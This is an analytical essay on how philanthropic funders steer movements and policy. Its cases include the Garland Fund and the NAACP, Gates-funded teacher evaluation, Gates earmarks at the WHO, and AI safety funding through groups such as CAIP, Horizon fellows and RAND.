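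The 3% figure doesn't refute Francis's argument, because a sum that is small to a funder can be very large to a grantee, and this was the biggest donation anyone had offered the NAACP. A better objection is that the NAACP's own counsel chose the focus on schools. The 1930 plan also covered railway cars, juries and housing, but in 1934, after the money ran short, Charles Hamilton Houston decided to concentrate on schools because the remaining budget was too small for anything else. NAACP lawyers then continued that work for twenty years. According to Witt, the organisation's leaders also believed that their newspaper campaign had sharply reduced lynchings by the mid-1920s, which would have given them their own reason to turn to other problems.

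The letters are good evidence that the Fund influenced the proposal, but weaker evidence that it set the NAACP's course for a generation. Francis herself accepts that the NAACP kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law.

### Flour and butter

Tax law can also influence which groups and tactics in a movement receive money. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2025) includes an argument that a modern Garland Fund would be significantly worse off financially if it favoured unions, which are not 501(c)(3) charities, while lawsuits still receive favourable tax treatment.

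Witt doubts that subsidising lawsuits changes a movement's tactics much. He argues that a movement that needs both lawsuits and organising will spread the savings across both, just as a baker whose flour gets cheaper makes more pie with the same recipe. He allows that the subsidy may affect the choice of tactics when members of a movement disagree about the right mix.

The analogy assumes that one baker buys both ingredients. An AI research institute with a grant for safety tests can't pass its savings to a lobbying group, and if the grant is for a named project, the institute can't even move them to another team. A general-support grant comes closer to what Witt has in mind, although a charity still has to stay within its lobbying limit.

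### Forests and climate

Foundations sometimes build the organisations that a movement comes to rely on. In the 1990s several of them backed forest certification, in which independent auditors inspect forests and wood from well-managed ones carries a label. In a 2007 study, the sociologist Tim Bartley found that the foundations had coordinated their grants to build a whole field, including certifiers and groups that created demand for the label. Protests continued, and the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Home Depot until the retailer promised in 1999 to favour certified wood. The foundations had given companies facing such campaigns a market scheme to join, and the scheme did not need a new law.

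For years, climate funders supported cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit, but a cap-and-trade bill died in the US Senate in 2010. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, counted 2,502 climate and energy grants, worth about $557 million, that 19 large foundations made between 2011 and 2015. Much of the money went to renewable energy, public communication and campaigns against fossil fuels, and very little to nuclear power or carbon capture. Nisbet thought the funders still viewed the problem too narrowly, even after their main strategy had failed.

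A climate funder could fairly reply that governments and companies spend far more on nuclear power than any foundation can, and that wind and solar were getting cheaper fast. Nisbet's count shows what the funders preferred, but not whether a broader set of grants would have led to a law.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It wanted a licensing system for the most advanced AI, with independent audits, tougher liability and emergency powers for the government. It also supported smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers. By its own count, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and in three cases an office accepted its edits to a draft bill.

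Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, put much of the blame on funders in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series. He complained that they had never told him what results would justify a grant, such as how many meetings or edited bills. He also looked up the grantmakers' careers and found about four academic-style researchers for every person with an advocacy background.

A former colleague of his was less sure. People who knew the funders said CAIP's own mistakes mattered more: it had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members early. And one funder, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed the group more than once.

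Channelling could lead to a closure like this, but so could an ordinary judgement that the group was badly run. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether funders back a better-run group with the same aims. Some months after CAIP closed, the former colleague knew of no other advocacy group working on comparably strong and detailed federal legislation. That suggests channelling, though a few months is little time for a successor to appear.

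### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe also used websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate the balance between research and advocacy in US AI governance. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. The count excludes technical safety researchers.

He had a stake in the answer, sorted people partly by snap judgement and did not publish the list. He left out CAIP's ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and the 22 at Epoch AI. Adding the ten as advocates and the 22 as researchers gives 3.4 researchers for each advocate. The two groups would be equal only if he had misclassified more than 70 advocates as researchers, so researchers probably do outnumber advocates.

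The right ratio of researchers to advocates is harder to determine. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters but five are no use to a single carpenter. The comparison works if the plans are already good. If advocates don't yet know which law would help, hiring more of them could get the wrong one passed.

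*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that the plans are good enough. Its author, who runs the think tank CeSIA and discloses this interest, points out that companies still do not follow basic practices that everyone in the field knows about, such as reporting incidents. The argument is convincing for incident reporting and for screening synthetic DNA orders, but less so for controlling systems much more capable than people, since the essay concedes that nobody has a reliable method for that.

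Funding looks more lopsided than staffing. Green-Lowe's former colleague guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year out of $800 million, went to groups that lobby directly, and thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for one technical laboratory, Redwood Research. That is more than $35 million a year, well above the $20 million guess for all direct lobbying groups.

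### Insiders, campaigners and calls for a pause

Funders differ a good deal in which advocates they support. In 2025 the only lobbying group on Open Philanthropy's public list of grants was Americans for Responsible Innovation, which covers present harms as well as catastrophic ones and had built the largest advocacy team in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported a wider range of groups: CAIP, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode, and PauseAI, which wants an international treaty against building AI that surpasses people. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, funded no 501(c)(4) groups.

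Funding for public campaigning varies between groups. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, has millions of dollars a year for publicity, though it depends on one donor. PauseAI's US branch, which has more than 15 local groups, was still looking for money in 2025.

Funders have reasons to be cautious about advocacy. A bad paper mostly wastes money, while a clumsy advocate can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. Congressional staff also have little time for AI, so a poor meeting may cost a better group its chance to meet with them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, suspects that funders are also cautious because they don't want to lose their influence with AI companies.

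AI policy could become more partisan, even if it is partisan already, as critics reply. CAIP's practice of courting offices in both parties is a better answer to that worry. To guard against bad laws, its former staff suggest putting an expiry date in the bill, which would at least force Congress to reconsider the law.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also accuses funders of often treating a second group with the same message as a duplicate. A legislator rarely changes her mind after one conversation and needs to hear the same thing several times from people who don't depend on each other. The essay cites research on doorstep canvassing, in which a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation.

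Hearing from more groups improves a person's judgment only if the groups have different funders or members of their own, because the grantees of a single foundation add little to that foundation's opinion.

Groups that lobby officials also have reasons to sound moderate regardless of who funds them. The same essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation in which about ten organisations named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign, but it had removed the page about risks from its own website because someone persuaded the staff that this would make it look more institutional.

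### Where the new money is going

Opinion within the field has moved towards advocacy. AI safety leaders at a February 2026 summit put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities, according to a survey that the essay reproduces. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January, was open to research and training programmes, among other things.

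*Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's main effort to create new groups, launched in September 2026. It looks for people to found AI safety organisations and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It offers as models the bodies that make other industries safer, such as aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Grants range from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The project hopes to find founders with mostly technical or entrepreneurial experience. Its list also includes communication skills, but not lobbying or political campaigning.

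This resembles forest certification, where foundations built institutions, more than it resembles a campaign for a law. It also resembles the Garland Fund's change of policy in 1929, since Coefficient Giving now sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job. But Project Tailwind also invites founders to pitch ideas that aren't on its list, and a new organisation has no existing agenda for a funder to redirect. A new organisation does need staff, and Coefficient Giving calls talent the bottleneck, so a well-paid new laboratory may draw people away from advocacy groups that can't match its salaries.

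Coefficient is also preparing for a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use the money, so the groups that grow now will be best placed to receive it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million a year, so if one or two of them changed their minds, the funding for lobbying groups could double.

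## How funded experts enter government

Congress calls witnesses from think tanks, and government offices hire from them. A few years after a foundation pays for a think tank's research, people the foundation funded may therefore be testifying about a bill or helping to write it. The terms they use may then appear in the law.

### Teacher evaluation

The best-documented example comes from US schools. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, teachers met the federal standard of quality under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 if they had a degree and a certificate. Reformers wanted to judge them by how much their pupils learned. The main method, value-added modelling, predicts pupils' test scores from their earlier scores and attributes any difference between the actual and predicted scores to the teacher. If a class was predicted to average 60 points and averages 64, its teacher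 gets credit for the extra 4.

The Gates and Broad foundations backed this idea and moved their grants towards national politics. Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange, who study education policy, found that the two foundations' grants to local non-profits fell 59% after inflation between 2005 and 2010, while their grants for national advocacy grew 140%, to nearly $60 million. The figures appear in a summary by Anthony Cody, a former teacher and a critic of the Gates Foundation.

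In 2009 The New Teacher Project, a non-profit, published *The Widget Effect*, which criticised schools for giving almost every teacher the same rating. Four foundations, including Gates, paid for it. Within a month Arne Duncan, President Obama's education secretary, used it in a speech. Several former Gates officials took senior jobs in his department, and Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange describe them as influential in drafting the Race to the Top programme. The education historian Diane Ravitch (2021), who opposes these reforms, reproduces that part of their paper.

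Race to the Top offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants in the middle of a recession. States scored points for using pupils' results to evaluate teachers and make decisions about their jobs. The administration also required evaluation reforms from any state that wanted an exemption from the targets in No Child Left Behind. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 states and Washington, DC, overhauled their teacher evaluation systems between 2009 and 2017.

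One foundation insider told Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange that Gates's support for the department "greatly affected how some of the early Obama education initiatives were formulated". This insider's account is strong evidence of the foundation's influence, but it also helped that politicians in both parties were already frustrated with American test scores and that states badly needed the money. Reckhow's *More than Patrons* attributes the rapid change to the alignment between foundations and the department, not to the grants alone.

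The Gates Foundation's research on teacher evaluation was supposed to precede new policies, but much of it came after them. The foundation committed $60 million to a study of how to identify good teachers, led by the Harvard economist Thomas Kane (Harvard Magazine, 2025). By the time the study ended in 2013, more than 40 states had adopted evaluation policies, according to *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023). In February 2013 the foundation's chief research officer presented the results to a House subcommittee (Cantrell, *Testimony of Steve Cantrell*, 2013). Melinda Gates told Education Week (2013), whose publisher also takes Gates money, that "some states went a little fast".

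### What witnesses told Congress

*How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn, 2021) examines congressional testimony on teacher quality from 2003 to 2015 and draws on interviews with 60 policy insiders. Witnesses whose organisations had received philanthropic grants were more likely to support teacher evaluation, while mentioning specific research made no difference to whether witnesses supported it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Financing the Policy Discourse* page describes its grant to Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange for this line of work.

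Funded and unfunded witnesses could differ because funders chose people who already differed or because the funding influenced them. The result on research is more worrying, because it suggests that legislators heard conclusions with little evidence they could check. The same researchers found that funders and advocacy groups sought quick acceptance of their ideas, and that this persuaded policymakers but limited the role of research in the debate.

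A companion study, *Building Consensus* (Galey-Horn, Reckhow and colleagues, 2019), coded testimony from 200 hearings from 2001 to 2015. Coders matched prepared and spoken statements to a list of policies that included broad goals, such as holding teachers accountable, and specific tools, such as value-added models. A supervisor checked the coding and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often coders agreed.

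This method probably exaggerates the consensus. The coders skipped the question-and-answer sessions, where doubts are most likely to come out, and the analysis left out statements of opposition because they were rare. One witness said that many tests were poor and that only about a third of pupils could have a value-added score. The coders counted this as support for evaluation "with multiple measures". That is accurate but incomplete, because the totals don't show that the witness distrusted the tests.

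The companion study also found that witnesses' support for these policies hardly varied by type of organisation, and witnesses from think tanks were no more supportive than others. This is consistent with the later result about funding, because foundations gave money to school districts as well as think tanks.

#### One funder, many experts

Citing the earlier paper, Cody reports that about 15% of congressional witnesses on teacher quality came from groups with Gates funding in 2003, and nearly 60% did in 2011. The chance that two witnesses picked at random both came from such groups therefore rose from about 2% to roughly a third. A member of Congress who heard two experts agree and assumed they were independent was much more likely to be wrong in 2011 than in 2003.

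The witnesses also relied on the same few documents. Between 2000 and 2016 they cited only nine reports three or more times, and only one of the nine was peer-reviewed. *The Widget Effect* was the fourth most cited. Another Gates insider said that when foundations commission such reports, "you pretty much know what the report is going to say".

The 60% figure may overstate the Gates Foundation's influence. The foundation funded large think tanks on the left and the right, and a grant may have been a small part of a group's budget. It may also have picked groups that Congress already invited often. In that case, its money had less effect on who testified, though the witnesses would still have shared a funder.

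A shared funder does not always produce agreement. The American Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank where Frederick Hess worked, had received $3.7 million from Gates since 2008, according to Education Week. Yet in September 2009 Hess told a hearing that value-added scores were imprecise and that the federal government should not prescribe them. Galey-Horn and colleagues found that witnesses rarely discussed uncertainty at such length. Hess later argued in Education Next's *How Education Philanthropy Can Accidentally Promote Groupthink and Bandwagonism* that people who know which opinions attract grants tend to soften their words, which he had often seen firsthand.

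### What pupils gained

Gates also paid three school districts and four charter-school networks to put the idea into practice, and then paid for an evaluation by the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research. The seven sites spent $597 million on the reforms from 2009 to 2016, including $237 million from Gates, according to *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019).

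The evaluators found no clear overall gain in test scores or graduation rates compared with similar schools elsewhere. High-school English improved in Pittsburgh and in the charter networks, but maths got worse in the charter networks' lower grades. The new systems hardly changed the ratings that *The Widget Effect* had criticized. By the end, most sites rated only 1% or 2% of teachers ineffective.

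Kane, who ran the foundation's measurement study, thinks this result is weak evidence about whether evaluation works. He points out in Education Next's *Develop and Validate — Then Scale* that most of the comparison schools were making similar changes, because Race to the Top had spread them. He also cites gains from better evaluation in Cincinnati, Chicago and Washington, DC.

He is right about the comparison schools, and the evaluators agree. But the national study by Bleiberg and colleagues avoids most of this problem. States adopted their reforms in different years, so the study could compare changes in scores between states that had started and states that had not. It found no average effect, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of 0.015 standard deviations in maths, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.6th. It did find improvement in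 a few places with exemplary systems, so Kane's examples may well be real. The policy still failed as a national programme, and by 2015 the federal government had stopped requiring it.

None of this shows that the witnesses were insincere. They had good evidence that pupils learn more from some teachers than from others, but much weaker evidence that states could use a rating system to act on those differences. More funding for people who doubted that a rating system would work might have slowed the adoption of such systems.

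### AI fellows

In AI policy, funders have paid for staff as well as witnesses. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set up a technology policy fellowship that trained people and placed them in full-time posts. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists 15 fellows in that year's group and $2,869,940 in funding, or about $191,000 per fellow including running costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar bodies, and five went into government, including two in the Senate.

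A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows worked for Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for advanced AI.

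By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, so the original donors are hard to identify.

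The records also show that fellows work on policy. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship mentioned "drafting legislation", and a profile published by Horizon credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls" on AI chips. A Horizon fellow was working for Senator Jim Banks when he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow helped shape it.

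Critics infer that the fellows carry their funder's priorities into these offices. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thinks fellows should not work on any subject where their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, fears that the fellows draw attention to speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic claims about AI. Even without screening, a fellowship that Open Philanthropy advertised and paid for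 was likely to attract people who already cared about catastrophic risks.

A fellow can also shift an office's attention without changing anyone's opinion. In the earlier example, a senator's staff spend 20 of their 100 weekly hours on AI. Adding a fellow who works 40 hours a week on AI alone raises the total to 140 hours, and at least 29% of that time goes to AI even if everyone else in the office drops the subject.

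### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, whose findings had been unwelcome to Gates, also receives large AI safety grants. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants.

Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email, said the plan wasn't final and denied that the grants had affected its recommendations. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley later included licensing in their framework for AI legislation. They could have got the idea from Alstott's plan, but also from Sam Altman, OpenAI's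 chief executive, who had urged Congress to require licences, or from many other people.

The evidence on the executive order is better. The Washington Examiner reports that in October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new limits on exports and a major executive action the White House was about to take. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Among many other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

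Matheny was in a position to know, though a chief executive has reasons to tell his staff that their work matters. "Informed" could mean that RAND supplied wording or that an official read a briefing. Officials might have listened to him without any grant from Open Philanthropy, because he had worked on technology policy in the same White House until June 2022. The grants probably let RAND produce more of this work, but it is much less clear whether they changed its conclusions.

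RAND's evaluation for Gates is some evidence that RAND can disappoint a funder. However, Gates had asked whether a programme worked, which researchers could measure with test scores. Open Philanthropy paid RAND to study dangers that funder already took seriously, and there is no comparable outcome data for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### The Cruz letters and the Buchanan documents

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about AI fellows. He was concerned that the fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", and named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were using the fellows to push an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes the letters.

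The funding and placements are documented, but Cruz inferred the company agenda, largely from Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. That inference fits some policies better than others. Anthropic supported export controls on chips, but one of its founders, Jack Clark, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, while people funded by Open Philanthropy were recommending it.

The Examiner based its April 2026 article on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Before joining RAND, Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The documents show that while he worked in the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran a programme at CSET, to work on AI policy. He made the hire under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow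 staff from universities and non-profits. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China.

Critics see a conflict of interest because Moskovitz funded CSET and had invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. The documents weaken part of that charge, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it kept paying Buchanan. Buchanan says that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

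The grants may still have mattered earlier, because they built the institution where Matheny worked with Buchanan, a colleague he could later recruit. The Examiner accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them. Many national security officials also wanted to keep advanced chips from China's military and did not need Anthropic's investors to persuade them.

### The case for fellowships

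Supporters of fellowships reply that Congress has too few people who understand AI. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, would prefer permanent experts in every relevant office, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower the staff. He told Politico that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Without a fellow, an office that can't afford an expert may rely on lobbyists for information.

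The practice is also much older than AI safety. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress for decades, and TechCongress places technologists there. Technology companies have also paid for AI fellows. A rule against outside funding would therefore cover many uncontroversial placements unless, as Stretton suggests, it applied only where the funder wants something from the office.

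Offices also choose and supervise their fellows. Horizon says that it doesn't direct fellows to particular offices and that the hosts decide what the fellows work on. Heinrich's office told Politico that his fellow always worked under senior aides. One fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee spent most of the time on semiconductor funding, which doesn't suggest that the fellow was there to spread fear of AI.

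Supervision protects an office best when the supervisor knows the subject. A senior aide can easily reject a bill that would embarrass the senator, but she is less likely to notice that a definition of "advanced AI" covers one kind of risk and leaves out another. The office wanted an expert for details like this. A second adviser with a different funder would help more than closer supervision.

### How to tell whether a fellow changed a bill

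Suppose a bill requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The best evidence that a funded fellow influenced the deadline would be a draft from before she arrived that allowed 30 days, followed by one in which she had changed it to 72 hours. If her memo cited a think tank with the same funder, the connection between the grant and the text would be fairly clear. The connection would be weaker if the senator had already called for 72 hours in a speech, or if the office had copied the deadline from a state law.

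Researchers could also compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and did not, measuring whether the first group's bills moved closer to the wording of papers by the funder's grantees. Including only offices that asked would help because senators who care about AI are more likely to want a fellow. Horizon could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random between equally suitable hosts. With only 15 congressional placements by late 2025, though, a modest effect would be very hard to detect.

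The drafts are hard to get. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a request like the one that produced the Buchanan documents would not work. The public cannot request records from Biden's own White House office until January 2030, and records of confidential advice may stay closed until 2037. Until then, the best sources are the aides who supervised the fellows. When Politico asked Blumenthal's office whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan, a spokesperson would not say.

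## How one large funder sets a field's priorities

If ten equal funders support a field, a researcher who offends one of them risks losing access to a tenth of the money. The risk rises to about three quarters when one funder supplies that share, as Coefficient Giving does among the main AI safety funders. With that much funding at stake, most people will avoid criticizing the funder, even if it has never punished a critic.

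A dominant funder's mistakes also do more damage. When ten funders disagree about which problem is most urgent, one of them will probably pay for the work the others neglect. Even if each of its grants is good, a single large funder influences which subjects lead to jobs, and students train in those. Ten years later, those students are the experts who review papers and advise officials, and they still judge success by the measures they learned to put in their grant reports.

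Global health is the best field for studying how one large funder sets priorities, because the Gates Foundation has dominated parts of it for about 25 years and publishes its grants.

### Where the Gates money went

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) analysed 1,094 grants that the foundation made between 1998 and 2007. The grants totalled $8.95 billion, of which 20 organisations received 65%. More than 97% of the money went to infectious diseases and less than 3% to chronic ones such as diabetes, according to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*. About half went to recipients in the United States.

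A foundation can legitimately specialise. Infectious diseases, for example, kill many children in poor countries, and drug companies have little reason to develop treatments for people who can't pay. Specialising becomes a problem when the foundation is much bigger than the other funders. *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity* reports that the Gates Foundation provided just over 8% of health aid in 2018, making it the third-largest source after the American and British governments. A funder's share can be far larger within one subject. *Evidence uptake is only part of the process*, drawing on interviews with people involved in the World Health Organization's malaria treatment guidelines, reports that the organization's malaria programme gets more than half of its operating budget from a single philanthropic donor.

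### The Kochi memo

Arata Kochi, the WHO's chief of malaria, complained about the Gates Foundation in a late 2007 memo to his director general, which The New York Times obtained the following February. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. He said each had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", so independent reviewers for research proposals were getting harder to find. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, a copy of the Times report, also includes a reply from Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work. Yamada denied that it held scientists captive and said, "We encourage a lot of external review."

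Both men could have been right, because a proposal can get outside review even when most of the available reviewers share a funder. Suppose 40 people in the world can competently judge a proposal for a malaria vaccine, and 30 of them work on projects with the same funder. If an editor picks three reviewers at random, there is a 41% chance that all three depend on that funder and only a 1% chance that none does. The editor can look for reviewers without that funding, but then the same ten people have to review every proposal.

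Kochi also disagreed with the foundation's strategy of trying to eradicate malaria, which hardly any experts expected to happen within decades. He thought the money would do more good buying mosquito nets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). The eradication goal changed what counted as a good vaccine. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes a new emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. A vaccinated person could still catch malaria but couldn't infect a mosquito, so the vaccine would help eliminate the parasite but be much less useful to the person who received it.

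The memo is one official's testimony, and Kochi had made mistakes of his own. In 2008 he publicised falls of 50–60% in child deaths in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. According to the blog Aid Watch, quoted in GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009), the figures came from a dubious report, and Bill and Melinda Gates kept repeating them after others had discredited them.

The later interviews on treatment guidelines give his worry some support. WHO staff and outsiders, including people from donor organisations, said that no donor directly influences the malaria programme's policy decisions. Yet the main donor pays for key posts in the programme and holds regular meetings to review its activities. One interviewee cited the proverb about who pays the piper when describing the donor's indirect influence.

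### Earmarked money at the WHO

Between 2000 and 2024 the Gates Foundation gave the WHO $5.5 billion in 640 grants, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, which summarises a 2025 study whose authors declared no outside funding. Kennedy and Thakrar found that every grant up to 2022 was earmarked, meaning that the recipient had to spend it on a purpose the donor had chosen.

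| Purpose (some overlap) | Amount | Share of Gates grants to the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | more than 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | more than half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Less than 1% of the foundation's funding to the WHO went to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide. That comparison is a little unfair to the foundation, because an eradication campaign has to keep spending even when deaths are close to zero, or the disease will spread again. A more useful question is whether the WHO could restore the balance with its other money.

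Suppose a health agency has a budget of $100 million, and its member states want $40 million spent on infectious diseases and $60 million on everything else. If donors earmark $30 million for infectious diseases, the agency can add $10 million of its own and carry out the plan. If they earmark $70 million, only $30 million is left for everything else, half of what the members wanted. So earmarks change an agency's priorities only when they exceed what it would have spent on that purpose anyway.

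The WHO has little room to compensate. About nine tenths of its income is voluntary, according to BMJ Group, and 87% of voluntary contributions in 2022–2023 were tightly earmarked, according to the WHO. Multiplying these shares suggests that the WHO can't redirect roughly 78% of its income. It also depends on the Gates Foundation more than the reverse. The foundation's grants supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, but the WHO received only 6.4% of the foundation's grant money from 2000 to 2024.

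Governments also earmark their contributions to the WHO. The largest givers of earmarked funds were the United States, the Gates Foundation and Germany, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that also receives Gates money. In 2022–2023 the United States paid $218 million in membership dues and $1.065 billion in voluntary funds, most of them earmarked (*The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*). According to the 2025 study, the member states are to blame because for four decades they have failed to raise their dues in line with the WHO's needs. They now plan for dues to cover half of its base budget by 2030.

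Voters can remove a government that earmarks its WHO funding badly, but they have no such power over a private foundation. Even with government funding, a patient in Malawi can't vote in the United States or Germany. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO a year later. If the ranking of the other funders hasn't changed, the WHO's largest funder after that departure is a private foundation.

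### What the money achieved

The Gates Foundation often paid when others wouldn't. *NEWS* (2012), a digest in a global health journal, reports that it joined governments and 13 drug companies in a nearly $800 million effort against ten tropical diseases that affected 1.4 billion people. In the same month it gave $750 million to the cash-short Global Fund, which funds work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. More recently, the American withdrawal helped leave the polio programme $2.3 billion short. Donors then pledged $1.9 billion, including $1.2 billion from the foundation, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Leaders Pledge $1.9 Billion to Polio Eradication*.

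Some of the health gains are large and well measured, but it is hard to say how much the foundation contributed to them. Wild polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 children in 1988 and about 100 in 2024. Most of that fall came before the foundation was a major funder, and its money has gone into the expensive final stage of eradication. In the Indian state of Bihar, routine immunisation rose from 18.6% in 2005 to 70% in 2011, and the foundation gave the state's chief minister an award for it.

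A funder can save many lives and still narrow a field. Whether the narrowing was worth it depends on what the neglected work would have achieved, which is hard to establish, partly because the foundation prefers results it can measure. Donors can count the children a vaccine campaign has reached, but if a health ministry prevents more deaths by training better nurses and fixing its supply chain, as it may, they can't identify which deaths it prevented.

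### "You swallow critique"

For *Private capital in a public field*, Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint (2026) interviewed people in German global health about the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research. Of the 29 people they approached, 11 took part. Several of the others declined because they feared that readers would recognise their views or that taking part would hurt them professionally.

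One person who did talk imagined running an office of 20 people who would lose their jobs without Gates Foundation money. "You take the money and you swallow critique," the person said, adding that the problem wasn't unique to Gates. A government official described a circle in which the foundation funds the Global Fund, the Global Fund funds campaign groups, and those groups ask governments for more money. Other interviewees valued the foundations for keeping programmes alive while public budgets shrank. One foundation employee doubted that the German government would have stayed so committed without the foundations' constant encouragement.

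Eleven interviews can't show how common self-censorship is, and fear of retaliation doesn't prove that anyone has retaliated. But self-censorship also limits the evidence, because the people with the most to lose are the least likely to give an interview. Journalists can't fully fill this gap. The Gates Foundation has given millions to newsrooms, including NPR, Der Spiegel and Al Jazeera, according to Undark (2025), a magazine published from MIT, which also takes Gates grants.

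### Present harms and speculative ones

Critics of AI safety funders similarly argue that money from people worried about catastrophe turned attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring, towards dangers that may never arrive. *WHO and artificial intelligence* summarises the complaint that talk of superintelligence is overly speculative, hides political motives and distracts from current harms. A commentary in The Wire Science adds that such talk suits AI companies, because warning about a hypothetical threat costs them far less than fixing the damage they do now.

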